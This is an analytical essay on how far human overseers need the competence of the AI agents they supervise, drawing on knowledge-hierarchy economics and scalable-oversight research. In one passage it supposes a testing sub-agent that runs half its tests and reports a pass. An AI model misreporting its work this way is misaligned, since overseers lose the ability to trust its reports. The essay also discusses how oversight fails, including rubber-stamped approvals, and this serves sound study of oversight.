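# Must an Overseer Match the Competence of the AI Agents It Supervises?

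## What does it take to supervise work you could not do yourself?

An overseer is a person or AI model that is responsible for work someone else does and has the power to direct, approve, correct or stop it. Overseers often lack the skills of those they supervise. A hospital director, for example, is responsible for operations she could not perform. Organizational economics, which studies how firms and other organizations divide work and decisions, has formal models of when such arrangements succeed. The same question now arises with AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One person can put a team of them to work on a subject she knows little about.

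For example, the manager of a group of medical clinics might want to know why so many patients miss their appointments, and want a program that picks which patients to phone the day before. She has never written software and has no training in statistics. She gives the job to a multi-agent system, in which one model, the orchestrator, divides the work among other models, the sub-agents. One sub-agent reads the published research on missed appointments, another cleans the clinics' records, and two more write and test the prediction program. By evening the orchestrator reports that the program works and requests permission to connect it to the live booking system. The manager must decide whether to approve this, and if the program skips the wrong patients, she will have to explain why.

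### Five kinds of competence

Whether she is competent to answer depends on what competence means here. It covers at least five abilities:

1. Doing the work. She would write the prediction program herself.
2. Solving the cases that the workers cannot. Two clinics' records contradict each other, the cleaning agent gets stuck, and she finds the way out.
3. Judging finished work. She can tell a sound program from one that merely runs.
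4. Knowing who should handle what. She knows which problems belong with a sub-agent, which with a hired statistician and which with the head nurse.
5. Knowing what outcome to aim for. She knows that a missed cancer follow-up matters more than a missed flu jab, and that patients without a telephone must not drop out of the scheme.

The manager clearly cannot do the work but knows what she wants from it. It is less certain whether she has the abilities in between, especially judgement.

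Usage data suggest that these abilities are separable in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). People in software-related occupations reached "verified success" in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. Command of the subject made a larger difference. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. An accountant who has never used Python but can say which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would rate as an expert on this scale, and the clinic manager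 may be in a similar position.

The comparison has a weakness that matters for her, though. Anthropic could not observe whether the code was any good afterwards, and a user saying they were satisfied counts towards verification. An overseer who cannot judge code may be satisfied too easily, and the measure would then record a success.

### What the overseer cannot see

Even an overseer who could do all the work would not see all of it. Economists call the party who delegates the principal and the party who acts the agent, and they distinguish two things a principal may not see. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does after taking the job, as when an employee on a fixed wage works less hard while the boss is out. Hidden information, or adverse selection, concerns what the agent knew before the deal, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and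 the buyer does not.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that hidden action and hidden information both arise between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. Each sub-agent works within its own context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once, and what it reads there stays private unless it passes it on. The orchestrator may see only part of a sub-agent's reasoning, or none of it. In the clinic case, a testing agent that runs half the tests and reports a pass is an example of hidden action. The problem is hidden information if the orchestrator gives the record-cleaning to a model that handles dates badly and has no way of knowing this. The manager is one level above the orchestrator and sees less than it does.

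Rauba and colleagues hold that such asymmetry does no harm while reports are truthful and incentives agree. They attribute the harm to goal divergence, the gap between what the agent pursues and what the overseer wants. This seems right about deceit but seems to understate the risk of honest error. A sub-agent that pursues exactly the manager's goal can still misread a column of dates and report the wrong ones, believing them correct.

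Goal divergence should therefore be distinguished from the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the agents and their overseer. A capability gap is only meaningful for a specific skill or kind of knowledge. The manager is far worse than her agents at programming, but she very probably knows much better than they do how her receptionists actually record a cancellation.

### Incentives, or knowledge and time

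Economists have mostly studied the two difficulties separately. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes one line of research on motivating people whose objectives diverge and a less developed one on coordinating people whose knowledge and attention are limited.

The incentive tradition grew from work by Leo Hurwicz and Theodore Groves in the 1970s. Researchers in this tradition assume that agents want something different from the principal, and look for the contract that gives them reason to act as the principal wants. Rauba and colleagues give an example in which a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a rich find, worth $2,000, from one third to two thirds, and a poor find is worth $500. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks. The owner foresees this, pays as little as possible,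 here zero, and expects ⅓ × 2,000 + ⅔ × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead pays a bonus of $100 for a rich find and nothing otherwise, the miner works hard and the owner expects ⅔ × (2,000 − 100) + ⅓ × 500, or about $1,433.

The owner in this example never watches the digging and need not know how to dig, but she must be able to recognize gold and know the odds well enough to set the bonus. So the contract removes the need for some abilities and makes others more important. The clinic manager has difficulty recognizing a good result, because for months a program that flags the wrong patients may look much like one that flags the right ones.

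The other tradition sets incentives aside. It goes back to Herbert Simon, who from the 1940s described organizations as ways of coping with the limits of human thought. Its first formal tool was team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. In team theory, all members share a single payoff, which depends on the state of the world *x* and on everyone's actions. Each member sees only a partial signal of *x* and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action. The problem is to find the rules that maximize the expected payoff.

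Management by exception fits this framework. Members act alone as long as their signals look normal. When any of them sees a signal on an agreed list of emergencies, they all meet to pool what they know, at a fixed cost. The designer must choose which signals to list, since a long list wastes everyone's time and a short one lets costly mistakes through. An orchestrator that must decide when to interrupt the clinic manager faces the same trade-off. Later models in this tradition assign a cost to knowledge itself. One of them is the knowledge hierarchy, in which each layer solves the problems that the layer below could not.

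Team theory's results depend heavily on the assumption that members share a goal. Under that assumption, giving a member more accurate information can never make the team worse off, because she could ignore it. Garicano and Prat point out that this does not always hold when interests conflict. Team theory's conclusions about how much an overseer must know are therefore most reliable when the overseer's and agents' goals differ little.

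### Scalable oversight

AI researchers came to the subject through the problem of training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the term "scalable oversight" for making good use of limited human supervision. Its running example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human evaluation, which is impractical to give every time. The robot might learn from a few such evaluations and from easier stand-ins, such as asking a person whether the room is clean or checking for visible dirt. The paper also considered a top-level agent that delegates to sub-agents, and noted in a footnote that the sub-agents might fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might fail to serve the human's.

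In that account, the overseer's time is scarce. Six years later, the emphasis had moved to her ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The paper built on Ajeya Cotra's proposal, known as sandwiching, which makes the problem testable before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the result. The paper reported a simplified trial, with an answer key in place of the experts. People who could question an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than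 they did unaided. The trial was small (ten participants, two of whom the researchers left out because they did too well unaided), and it used multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from a booking system.

Later work still gives limited time and limited ability as the two causes of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones, and adds that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI models. The clinic manager could use another model to review the code, but she would then need a reason to trust its review.

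Much of this research concerns training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of work that a team of agents produces.

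### How people supervise agents now

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues that placing a person in the loop does little by itself. According to the report, effective oversight needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Builders of agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation. Of the four, only knowledge is a competence of the overseer in the ordinary sense. Observation and control depend largely on what the builders and the overseer's employer provide, so even a well-qualified overseer can fail without them.

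Observing agents is harder than it sounds because they can produce so much text. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system made up of an orchestrator and four specialized agents. Its task was to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The five agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

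Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory bears more directly on judgement. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fruit flies move with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and someone checking only the output would have missed the error. A researcher found it by going through the procedure, and he recognized it because he knew how the laboratory does such analyses.

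On another task the same researcher had a much easier check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on a plot should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. This check takes some knowledge of flies but hardly any of programming. It would not catch an error that shifts every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look fine. These are anecdotes from one laboratory, but they cast doubt on the idea that judging work takes a single level of skill.

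Even people who have the skill to check an agent's work do not always use it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among less careful reviewers, 67% did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Many took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee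 of correct code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests with an automated check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. These caveats do less to explain the decline over a session, which has nothing to do with what the testers knew.

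The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them. Wu and colleagues found something similar. Developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%), and much less often because of a risky command (34%). This could be because people oversee best when the question is what they want, or because plans go wrong more often than commands do. We cannot separate the two explanations with these figures.

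### Which abilities, and how much of each

Which of the five abilities the overseer must have, and to what level, depends on the capability gap, goal divergence, how much of the work she can observe and how much time she has. To work this out, we also need a measure for each ability. For judgement, the natural measure is the detection rate, the probability that an overseer who inspects a faulty piece of work notices the fault. The testers' 13.6% is a rough estimate of this rate, but it doesn't separate those who never looked from those who looked and saw nothing wrong. For solving hard cases, the measure is the share of the problems reaching her that she can settle.

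The arrangement may also require an ability that the clinic manager herself does not need. A bonus made up for the mine owner's ignorance of digging, and a hired statistician might make up for the manager's ignorance of statistics, provided she knows when to call one. She knows her patients and what the program is for, but it is unclear whether that is enough to answer the orchestrator's request or whether somebody has to be able to read the code.

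## What must a manager know if workers bring only the hard problems?

In economics, the standard model of exception handling comes from Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers deal with routine problems and pass up only those they cannot solve. Like team theory, the model assumes a shared goal. It also assumes that knowledge is costly to acquire and that the people who have it are short of time. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2014 survey of later research, quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's summary, "Direction substitutes for education", meaning that a worker who can ask for directions does not have to learn the whole trade.

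In Garicano's model, a worker meets one problem in each unit of time, say a day, and produces one unit of output if he solves it and nothing if he doesn't. The problems lie on a line in order of frequency, with the most common at zero and rarer ones further out. Learning to solve them costs the same amount, *c*, per unit of length anywhere on the line, so a "hard" problem in this model is a rare one. The agent that cleans the clinics' records might meet dates in two formats every day and only once meet a clinic that enters cancellations as appointments of zero minutes, though the zero-minute appointments may be no more difficult to fix.

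A worker who is stuck can refer the problem to a helper, which takes *h* units of the helper's time. The helper spends this time even if she doesn't know the answer, because she has to hear the problem first. Garicano also assumes that someone who cannot solve a problem cannot tell who could. If workers could label their problems, they would send each one straight to the right specialist and would have little use for a hierarchy. The last quantity is λ, the predictability of the work. The higher λ is, the more of the work consists of a few common problems.

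### Why a hierarchy forms

Garicano shows that the best organization under these costs has four features, and the reasoning behind each is short.

People specialize in either producing or helping because learning takes the same effort however often they use what they learn. Two people who split their days between producing and helping must each learn both jobs. If one produces all day and the other helps all day, they get through the same work, but each has to learn only one job.

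Managers' knowledge does not overlap with workers' knowledge. A manager (Garicano's term is "problem solver") sees only problems that a worker could not solve. She would never use anything the workers also know, so learning it would be wasted effort.

Workers learn the common problems and managers the exceptions. Suppose instead that the workers knew a stretch of the line that made up 1% of the stream, while their manager knew an equally long stretch that made up 5%. If they swapped, neither would have more to learn, and four fewer of every hundred problems would go to the manager. With *h* = 0.2, that would free 0.8 days of her time. Such swaps keep saving time until workers at the bottom handle the most common problems and managers at the top handle the rarest.

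Each layer receives only the problems that the layer below left unsolved, and every referral takes the same *h*. Higher layers therefore need fewer people, which makes the organization a pyramid.

### The formulas and a worked example

To get exact answers, Garicano assumes that the frequencies follow an exponential distribution. Someone who has learned to solve the problems from zero to *z* then solves a share 1 − e^(−λz) of all problems. This distribution is convenient because, after the workers solve the common problems, the frequencies of the remaining ones follow the same shape. Each layer of managers therefore faces the same choice as the layer below it.

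Let *k* be the length of line that each worker learns and *m* the length that each manager learns. Let *D* be what it costs the organization when somebody passes a problem up, counting the time and learning of everyone who may then have to deal with it. Workers should keep learning until a little more knowledge costs as much as it saves, which happens when λe^(−λk)*D* = *c*. A manager handles 1/*h* problems a day, so her learning costs only *hc* per problem, and she should stop when λe^(−λm)*D* = *hc*. Dividing one condition by the other gives the difference between *k* and *m*. A further condition settles their size. A person's time must be worth the same in both roles, since otherwise it would pay to move people from one to the other. Together these give:

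- Each manager learns an interval of length *m* = (1/λ) ln(λ/*c* − ln *h*).
- Each worker learns an interval of length *k* = *m* + (1/λ) ln *h*. Since *h* is below one, its logarithm is negative and workers learn less than managers.
- The span of control, the number of workers per manager, is λ/*c* − ln *h*. The same ratio holds between each layer of managers and the next.

The formulas apply when the organization can add as many layers as it likes and *k* comes out above zero. (If it does not, the workers learn nothing and pass everything up.)

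With λ = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, a referral takes up a fifth of a manager's day. A person working alone should learn until the next unit of knowledge would add no more output than it costs to learn, which happens at 2.30 on the line. He then solves 90% of his problems, and subtracting the 0.23 cost of his knowledge leaves a net output of 0.67.

In the hierarchy, λ/*c* − ln *h* is 10 + 1.61, or about 11.6. Each manager learns an interval of ln 11.6 = 2.45, and each worker an interval of 2.45 − 1.61 = 0.84. The workers solve 57% of their problems and refer the other 43% to a manager. Each worker takes up 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.086 of a manager's day, so one manager can support 1/0.086 = 11.6 workers. Net output per head, counting the managers, who produce nothing themselves, is 1 − *ck* − *c*/λ, or 0.82, which is more than a fifth higher than when people work alone.

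An organization of 1,000 people would have about 914 workers, 79 managers above them and 7 managers above those. Out of 1,000 problems, the workers would solve 569 and the first layer of managers 394, leaving 37 for the top layer.

### A manager who would make a poor worker

The manager's knowledge in this example runs from 0.84 to 3.29 on the line. She has learned only slightly more than a person working alone, but a different part of the line. If she took a worker's place, she would solve 39% of the incoming problems, while her workers solve 57%. So in the basic model, a manager needs only knowledge that her workers lack.

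Of the five abilities an overseer might have, the overseer in this model therefore needs only the ability to solve the cases that the workers cannot. The others are unnecessary partly because of the model's design and partly because of its assumptions. Nobody has to know who should handle which problem, because every unsolved problem takes the same route upwards. Nobody has to judge finished work, because a problem is either solved or plainly unsolved. Everyone already agrees on the goal. Under these conditions, the clinic manager could supervise the record-cleaning agent if she could sort out the two clinics whose records contradict each other, even though she could not have cleaned an ordinary record herself.

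The formulas assume that managers can also pass problems up, and in the example they pass up about 9% of what they receive, but this manager has no one above her. With only one layer of managers, the same reasoning implies that she learns an interval of 3.91, solves 98% of what reaches her, and supports about 13 workers. Net output per head is 0.80. The organization loses very little by having a single layer, but the manager has to learn 60% more than she would if she could pass problems up.

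### If the manager must know the workers' job too

In many trades, people must learn the routine work before they can learn the exceptions. Surgeons, for example, learn to do an ordinary operation before they study rare complications. In an extension of Garicano's model that covers this case, a manager must know everything that the people below her know.

In the worked example, the first layer of managers would then have to learn the whole line from 0 to 3.29, instead of only 2.45 units of it. The second layer would have to learn up to 5.75, and a third up to 8.20. At 0.1 per unit, a third-layer manager's education would cost 0.82, as much as the average member of the organization produces. She would never use most of that knowledge, because the layers below solve those problems before they reach her.

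Overlap also limits how many layers the hierarchy should have. Without it, each new layer takes no more resources per problem than the last, so a large enough organization always gains by adding another. With overlap, each new layer takes more resources per problem than the last, until adding another no longer raises net output. The difference already appears at the second layer of managers, which raises net output per head by 0.010 without overlap and by 0.008 with it.

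Having managers learn what their workers already know reduces the organization's total output only slightly. If the example's pyramid kept its shape and every manager learned everything below her, net output per head would fall only from 0.82 to 0.81, because few people are managers and very few are senior ones. A hospital likewise loses little by requiring its heads of surgery to be surgeons. This is much less clear for AI agents, because the person who must do the extra learning may be the only human involved. The clinic manager has only until this evening to learn statistics and programming, and she has no staff of a thousand to make the time spent learning a small share of the total.

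### Agents at the bottom of the hierarchy

A developer trains an AI model once and can then run many copies of it, so knowledge at the bottom of such a hierarchy is cheap. The hierarchy model makes a clear prediction for this case. The table compares the example with variants in which one cost or condition changes.

| Case | Workers solve | Workers refer | Span of control | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
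| Original example | 57% | 43% | 11.6 | 0.82 |
| Everyone learns at half the cost | 77% | 23% | 21.6 | 0.88 |
| Only the workers learn at half the cost | 80% | 20% | 24.4 | 0.87 |
| A referral takes half the time | 19% | 81% | 12.3 | 0.88 |
| The work is half as predictable (λ = 0.5) | 24% | 76% | 6.6 | 0.74 |

When workers can learn more easily, each manager can supervise roughly twice as many of them, because they know more and ask less. Easier communication raises output about as much as easier learning does, but workers then learn very little and ask about almost everything. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this second effect to explain part of the change in American wages since the late 1980s. They argue that better communication let experts serve more people, which raised experts' pay and made differences in knowledge among everyone else matter less. AI makes these two changes easy to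 confuse, because a language model can both hold knowledge and make it quicker to ask somebody about a problem.

The third row is closest to the clinic manager's position. When only the workers' learning gets cheaper, the manager's interval stays almost the same length (2.50, up from 2.45), but it shifts from between 0.84 and 3.29 to between 1.59 and 4.09. The workers have taken over nearly a third of what she knew, and she has to learn to solve rarer problems instead. If the agents improved until they could solve 96% of problems unaided, they would cover everything the original manager knew, and she couldn't solve any of the problems they still brought her. Determining whether a manager in that position could add anything would require a different kind of model.

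The span equals 1/(*h* × *r*), where *r* is the share of problems that workers refer, and an organization could try to measure both quantities. If agents referred 10% of their problems, and each referral took a fifth of a day of the manager's time, one person could supervise 50 agents. This assumes that each agent meets one problem a day, as the human workers do. An agent that works ten times as fast refers ten times as many problems in the same period, so the span falls from 50 to 5, although the manager still oversees the same amount of work.

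How often people get involved in the agents' work may be a poor estimate of *r*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that people remain involved even as some components become automated. Suppose a company counted its code changes and found that 88% had needed a person to steer or contribute. Using 88% as the referral share in the worked example reduces the span to 1/(0.2 × 0.88), or about 5.7.

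The company should not plan around that number, because its 88% is not a pure referral rate. In Garicano's model, a worker refers a problem after getting stuck. But a person who steers a code change may have set its direction at the outset or stepped in unasked, and a person who contributes may have written part of it because that was quicker. A change to a large program also contains many small problems. If the agent solves 49 of 50 and a person solves the last, the change counts as one that needed a person, but the referral rate in the model's terms is 2%. The company would also have to measure *h*, since the same 88% would allow a span of about 114 if steering took a hundredth of a day.

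Overseers also spend a lot of time reviewing work that agents submit as finished. This isn't exception handling, and managers in Garicano's model never have to do it. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that her team's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code that developers produced but not the amount of software that the firms shipped. An article on the French site Developpez, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*, reports that review times rose by 49% and review requests nearly doubled.

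A manager can supervise far fewer agents if she has to check the problems they report as solved. If the agents refer 10% of their problems to her, each of which takes her 0.2 days, and she spends 0.1 days checking each of the others, then each agent takes up 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 of her day, and she can supervise nine. That is fewer than the 11.6 workers she could support when they brought her 43% of their problems and she could trust their solutions to the rest.

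### Models of generative AI in a two-layer firm

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds this burden to Garicano's framework. The paper models a firm with two layers, workers and experts, that can add generative AI to either. The AI has a range of tasks it can attempt and a hallucination rate, which is how often it gives wrong answers that look right. These are separate, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more reliable. Workers or experts must spend time checking and correcting the AI's output.

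How much the workers then need to know depends on how the firm uses the AI. If the AI does the workers' tasks and the workers check the results, the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers. The firm can hire less knowledgeable workers if the AI extends what each worker can do, answers workers' questions before they reach an expert, or helps the experts answer faster.

In all four arrangements, the span of control first shrinks as the AI improves, then grows. Where the AI automates the workers' tasks, early progress reduces the number of workers a firm needs but leaves the experts with about as much to do. In the other arrangements, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, which at first adds more problems to the experts' load than the AI removes. The prediction that giving workers easier access to knowledge widens the span therefore seems right for very capable agents, but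 it could be wrong for some time before agents become that capable.

Xu and colleagues cite two employment studies in support of their results. In one, early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. In the other, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10% within six quarters. This pattern fits their theory, but they developed the theory partly to explain it, so it isn't an independent test. They also assume exactly two layers, so they cannot say whether a firm would benefit from a layer of checkers between its agents and its experts.

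Their most important premise for the overseer's competence is that people can verify AI output only within their own area of expertise. If this is right, the result that a manager need not know what her workers know fails when workers make errors that look like correct answers. Whoever checks the work then needs the workers' knowledge as well as knowledge of the exceptions. This duplicates learning, as in the overlapping case, but the checker uses the duplicated knowledge every day instead of leaving it idle.

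However, Xu and colleagues assume this premise without testing it, and it is probably too strong. The fruit-fly researcher knew hardly any programming but verified a program's output by looking for alternating legs on a plot. Checks like this don't exist for every task, and they miss some errors, but where they exist, the overlap can be much smaller than the workers' full knowledge.

### Two assumptions that Garicano names

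Garicano himself notes that the results rest on two assumptions. One is that all workers are equally able. Anyone in the model can learn any interval of the line at the same cost *c*, and managers and workers differ only in what they have chosen to learn. This makes the manager's post easy to fill, because anyone the organization picks can learn the required interval, from 0.84 to 3.29.

Later models drop this assumption and let people differ in skill from the start. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that in these models more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams and work with more knowledgeable workers, because an expert's time is worth most when her workers can already handle nearly everything. A study of American law firms by Garicano and Thomas Hubbard found this pattern. In both the models and the firms, the most knowledgeable people end up at the top. AI agents, however, may know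 more than their manager, since the clinic manager cannot learn statistics as easily as the developer can add it to a model, and for some of the exceptions there may be no human expert to hire.

The other assumption is that the organization can see which problems come in and which ones the workers solve, so it can tell whether a worker has referred the right cases. A worker therefore cannot refer an easy problem to save effort, or keep a hard one and pretend to have solved it. If the organization cannot see this, it has to give workers a reason to refer honestly, and even an honest worker may not notice that a problem is beyond him. If the record-cleaning agent unknowingly misreads a column of dates, it will not refer the problem to the clinic manager, even if she could have solved it.

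## Can a manager who knows less than the workers add anything?

In Garicano's basic model of exception handling, a manager can be useful even if she would make a poor worker, because she has learned to solve rare problems that her workers cannot. This works only if people can learn the rare problems without first learning the common ones. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that they cannot. Their model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, and anyone who can solve a problem can also solve every easier one. A manager who knows less than her workers therefore cannot help them. How far this applies to the clinic manager depends on whether her abilities and her agents' abilities fit on one scale.

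### One scale of knowledge

Each person in the model has a fixed level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1. Problems of every difficulty in that range are equally common, so *z* is the share of problems that the person can solve alone. A firm can employ one person working alone, or several workers and a "solver" who helps them when they get stuck. As in Garicano's model, each request takes a share *h* of the solver's day, even if she cannot answer it. Workers at level *z* refer a share 1 − *z* of their problems, so she can help 1/(*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers, which is her span of control.

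Suppose each request takes a fifth of a solver's day and the workers are at 0.6. One solver can then serve 12.5 workers. They meet 12.5 problems a day, solve 7.5 and bring her the other 5. A solver at 0.8 can answer half of these, the ones between 0.6 and 0.8, so she adds 2.5 solved problems a day, compared with the 0.8 she would solve working alone.

If the solver is at 0.5 instead, every problem that reaches her has a difficulty above 0.6, so she can solve none of them. She spends the whole day listening and adds nothing, whereas on her own she would have solved half a problem. So no firm in the model hires a solver who knows less than its workers.

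Knowing slightly more than the workers isn't enough either. A solver at level *s* hears 1/*h* problems a day and can solve a share (*s* − *z*)/(1 − *z*) of them. Helping is a better use of her time than working alone only if this share exceeds *h* × *s*. If workers solve 90% of their problems and each request takes a fifth of a day, her level must be at least about 0.918. At that level, she can solve about 18% of the problems they bring her.

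### Basic and advanced AI

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents. The agents all have the same level of knowledge because firms run copies of the same model. Each can be a worker, be a solver or work alone. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there are still more problems than people and agents together can take on.

The AI is "basic" if it knows about as much as the people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if it knows about as much as those who were solvers. Both terms are therefore relative to what people know. In one of the paper's examples, people's knowledge is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and a request takes half a day. Before AI, everyone below about 0.76 is a worker and everyone above it is a solver, so an AI at 0.425 is basic and one at 0.85 is advanced.

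| | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents do | Routine work | Routine work and helping |
| Who helps the agents that do routine work | The most knowledgeable people | The most knowledgeable people |
| Who helps the least knowledgeable people | People who used to be workers themselves | AI agents |
| Which way people move | From routine work to helping | From helping to routine work |

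With basic AI, the top experts switch from helping people to helping agents, which make better workers than any person with knowledge below 0.425. The people who remain workers take their questions to less knowledgeable helpers than before, so they get less done. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts lost contact with senior partners as AI took over work that had involved the juniors. The study fits the prediction, though they present it as anecdotal evidence.

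Advanced AI gives the least knowledgeable people a better helper than they could have had before. People with knowledge levels between 0.76 and 0.85, who used to answer questions, go back to routine work. Supervising agents is worthwhile only for someone who knows much more than they do. If each request takes her half a day, a person must reach about 0.92 before she gets more done by helping agents than by working alone, and only 8% of people in the example know that much.

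No one in either case helps an agent that knows more than they do. If only the clinic manager's knowledge of programming and statistics counts, the model gives her a different job, in which she takes on the problem herself and asks the AI when she gets stuck. But the model describes only who answers whose questions. Garicano (2025) writes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, a set of slides on the paper, that hierarchies "reflect knowledge, not power". Someone who gets every answer from an AI may still have to approve the result.

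That kind of responsibility can keep people in work even if they don't help solve problems. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens when there is more computing power than problems to use it on. If the AI can work without people, everyone who knows less than it does becomes unemployed, and those who know more stay on to handle its exceptions. If every job still needs a person, for judgement, accountability or some physical act, everyone keeps a role, but deep knowledge earns a much smaller premium. In radiology, his example, AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Garicano attributes this to legal liability and the variety of real cases, though only the variety of cases suggests that radiologists improve the diagnosis.

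### The supervision threshold

In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano uses the term "supervision threshold" for the level of knowledge a person needs to correct an AI. He puts it at the AI's own level, since you need to be smarter than the AI to see its mistakes. Below the threshold, a person's review does not improve the AI's output. His example is a pupil who hands in ChatGPT essays that are much better than her own. She cannot see what is wrong with them, and because she never practises writing, she never learns to. He has a similar worry about junior lawyers and consultants, who used to become experts by doing the routine work that AI now does. As AI improves, the threshold rises and fewer people remain above it.

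Someone who reviews an AI's finished answers, instead of solving the problems it refers to her, may spoil correct work as well as fix errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong answers she sees but changes 3% of the right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 90 answers out of 100 right, she corrects 3 and spoils 2.7, so her review helps slightly. If the AI improves to 98 out of 100, she corrects 0.6 and spoils 2.9, so her review makes the work worse and she falls below the threshold, although her skill has not changed.

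However, she could get back above it without learning anything, by overruling the AI only when she is very sure. If she corrects 10% of the wrong answers and spoils one right answer in a thousand, she corrects 0.2 and spoils 0.1. So requiring her to be smarter than the AI seems too strict. A person who could answer far fewer than 98 of the questions can still improve the result, if she knows which few errors she can recognize.

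Garicano's threshold also assumes that people have trouble seeing an AI's mistakes. In the interview he agrees that this is often untrue, and that people now spend time fixing silly mistakes by systems that do things no person could. He says the world would be different if AI did all the difficult work and anyone could correct it. He keeps the assumption because he is thinking of law and consulting firms, where he expects senior people to see what the AI has missed. An agent that can write the clinics' prediction program might still forget that a patient without a telephone cannot take a phone call, and the manager would notice. A model that ranks competence on a single scale rules out this kind of mistake.

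### Breadth and depth

Ferreira and Sah's *Who gets to the top?* (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2012) replaces the single scale of competence with breadth and depth of knowledge. In their model, a specialist has deep knowledge of few fields and a generalist has shallower knowledge of more. People higher up the hierarchy have broader knowledge, and they show that no one-dimensional measure, such as talent, can explain who belongs at which level. The formulas below come from an earlier draft, *Generalists versus Specialists in Organizations* (2001).

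An organization must decide whether to go ahead with a project whose value is the sum of *n* parts, minus a fixed cost. Each part has a specialist who sees exactly what it is worth but cannot understand reports about the other parts. A generalist sees none of the parts herself. She gets a report on each one and understands it imperfectly, so her estimate is the part's true value plus random noise. Everyone wants the project to succeed, so nobody has a reason to lie.

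A specialist who makes the decision uses one accurate figure and guesses the rest, while a generalist uses *n* inaccurate figures, one from each specialist. The generalist should decide if *n* is at least 1 + *v*, where *v* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the quantity reported. With three specialists, *v* can be as high as 2, so the generalist can decide as well as any of them even when two thirds of the variation in what she hears is misunderstanding.

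In the clinic case, suppose one agent has studied the prediction program, another the clinics' records and a third the booking system. Each knows how much its own part would add to or take from next year's budget. Before they looked, each part's effect on the budget was as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The program is worth $12,000 in filled appointments, but correcting old phone numbers would cost $9,000 and changing the booking system $8,000. Based only on what it knows, the program's agent would go ahead, and the clinics would lose $5,000.

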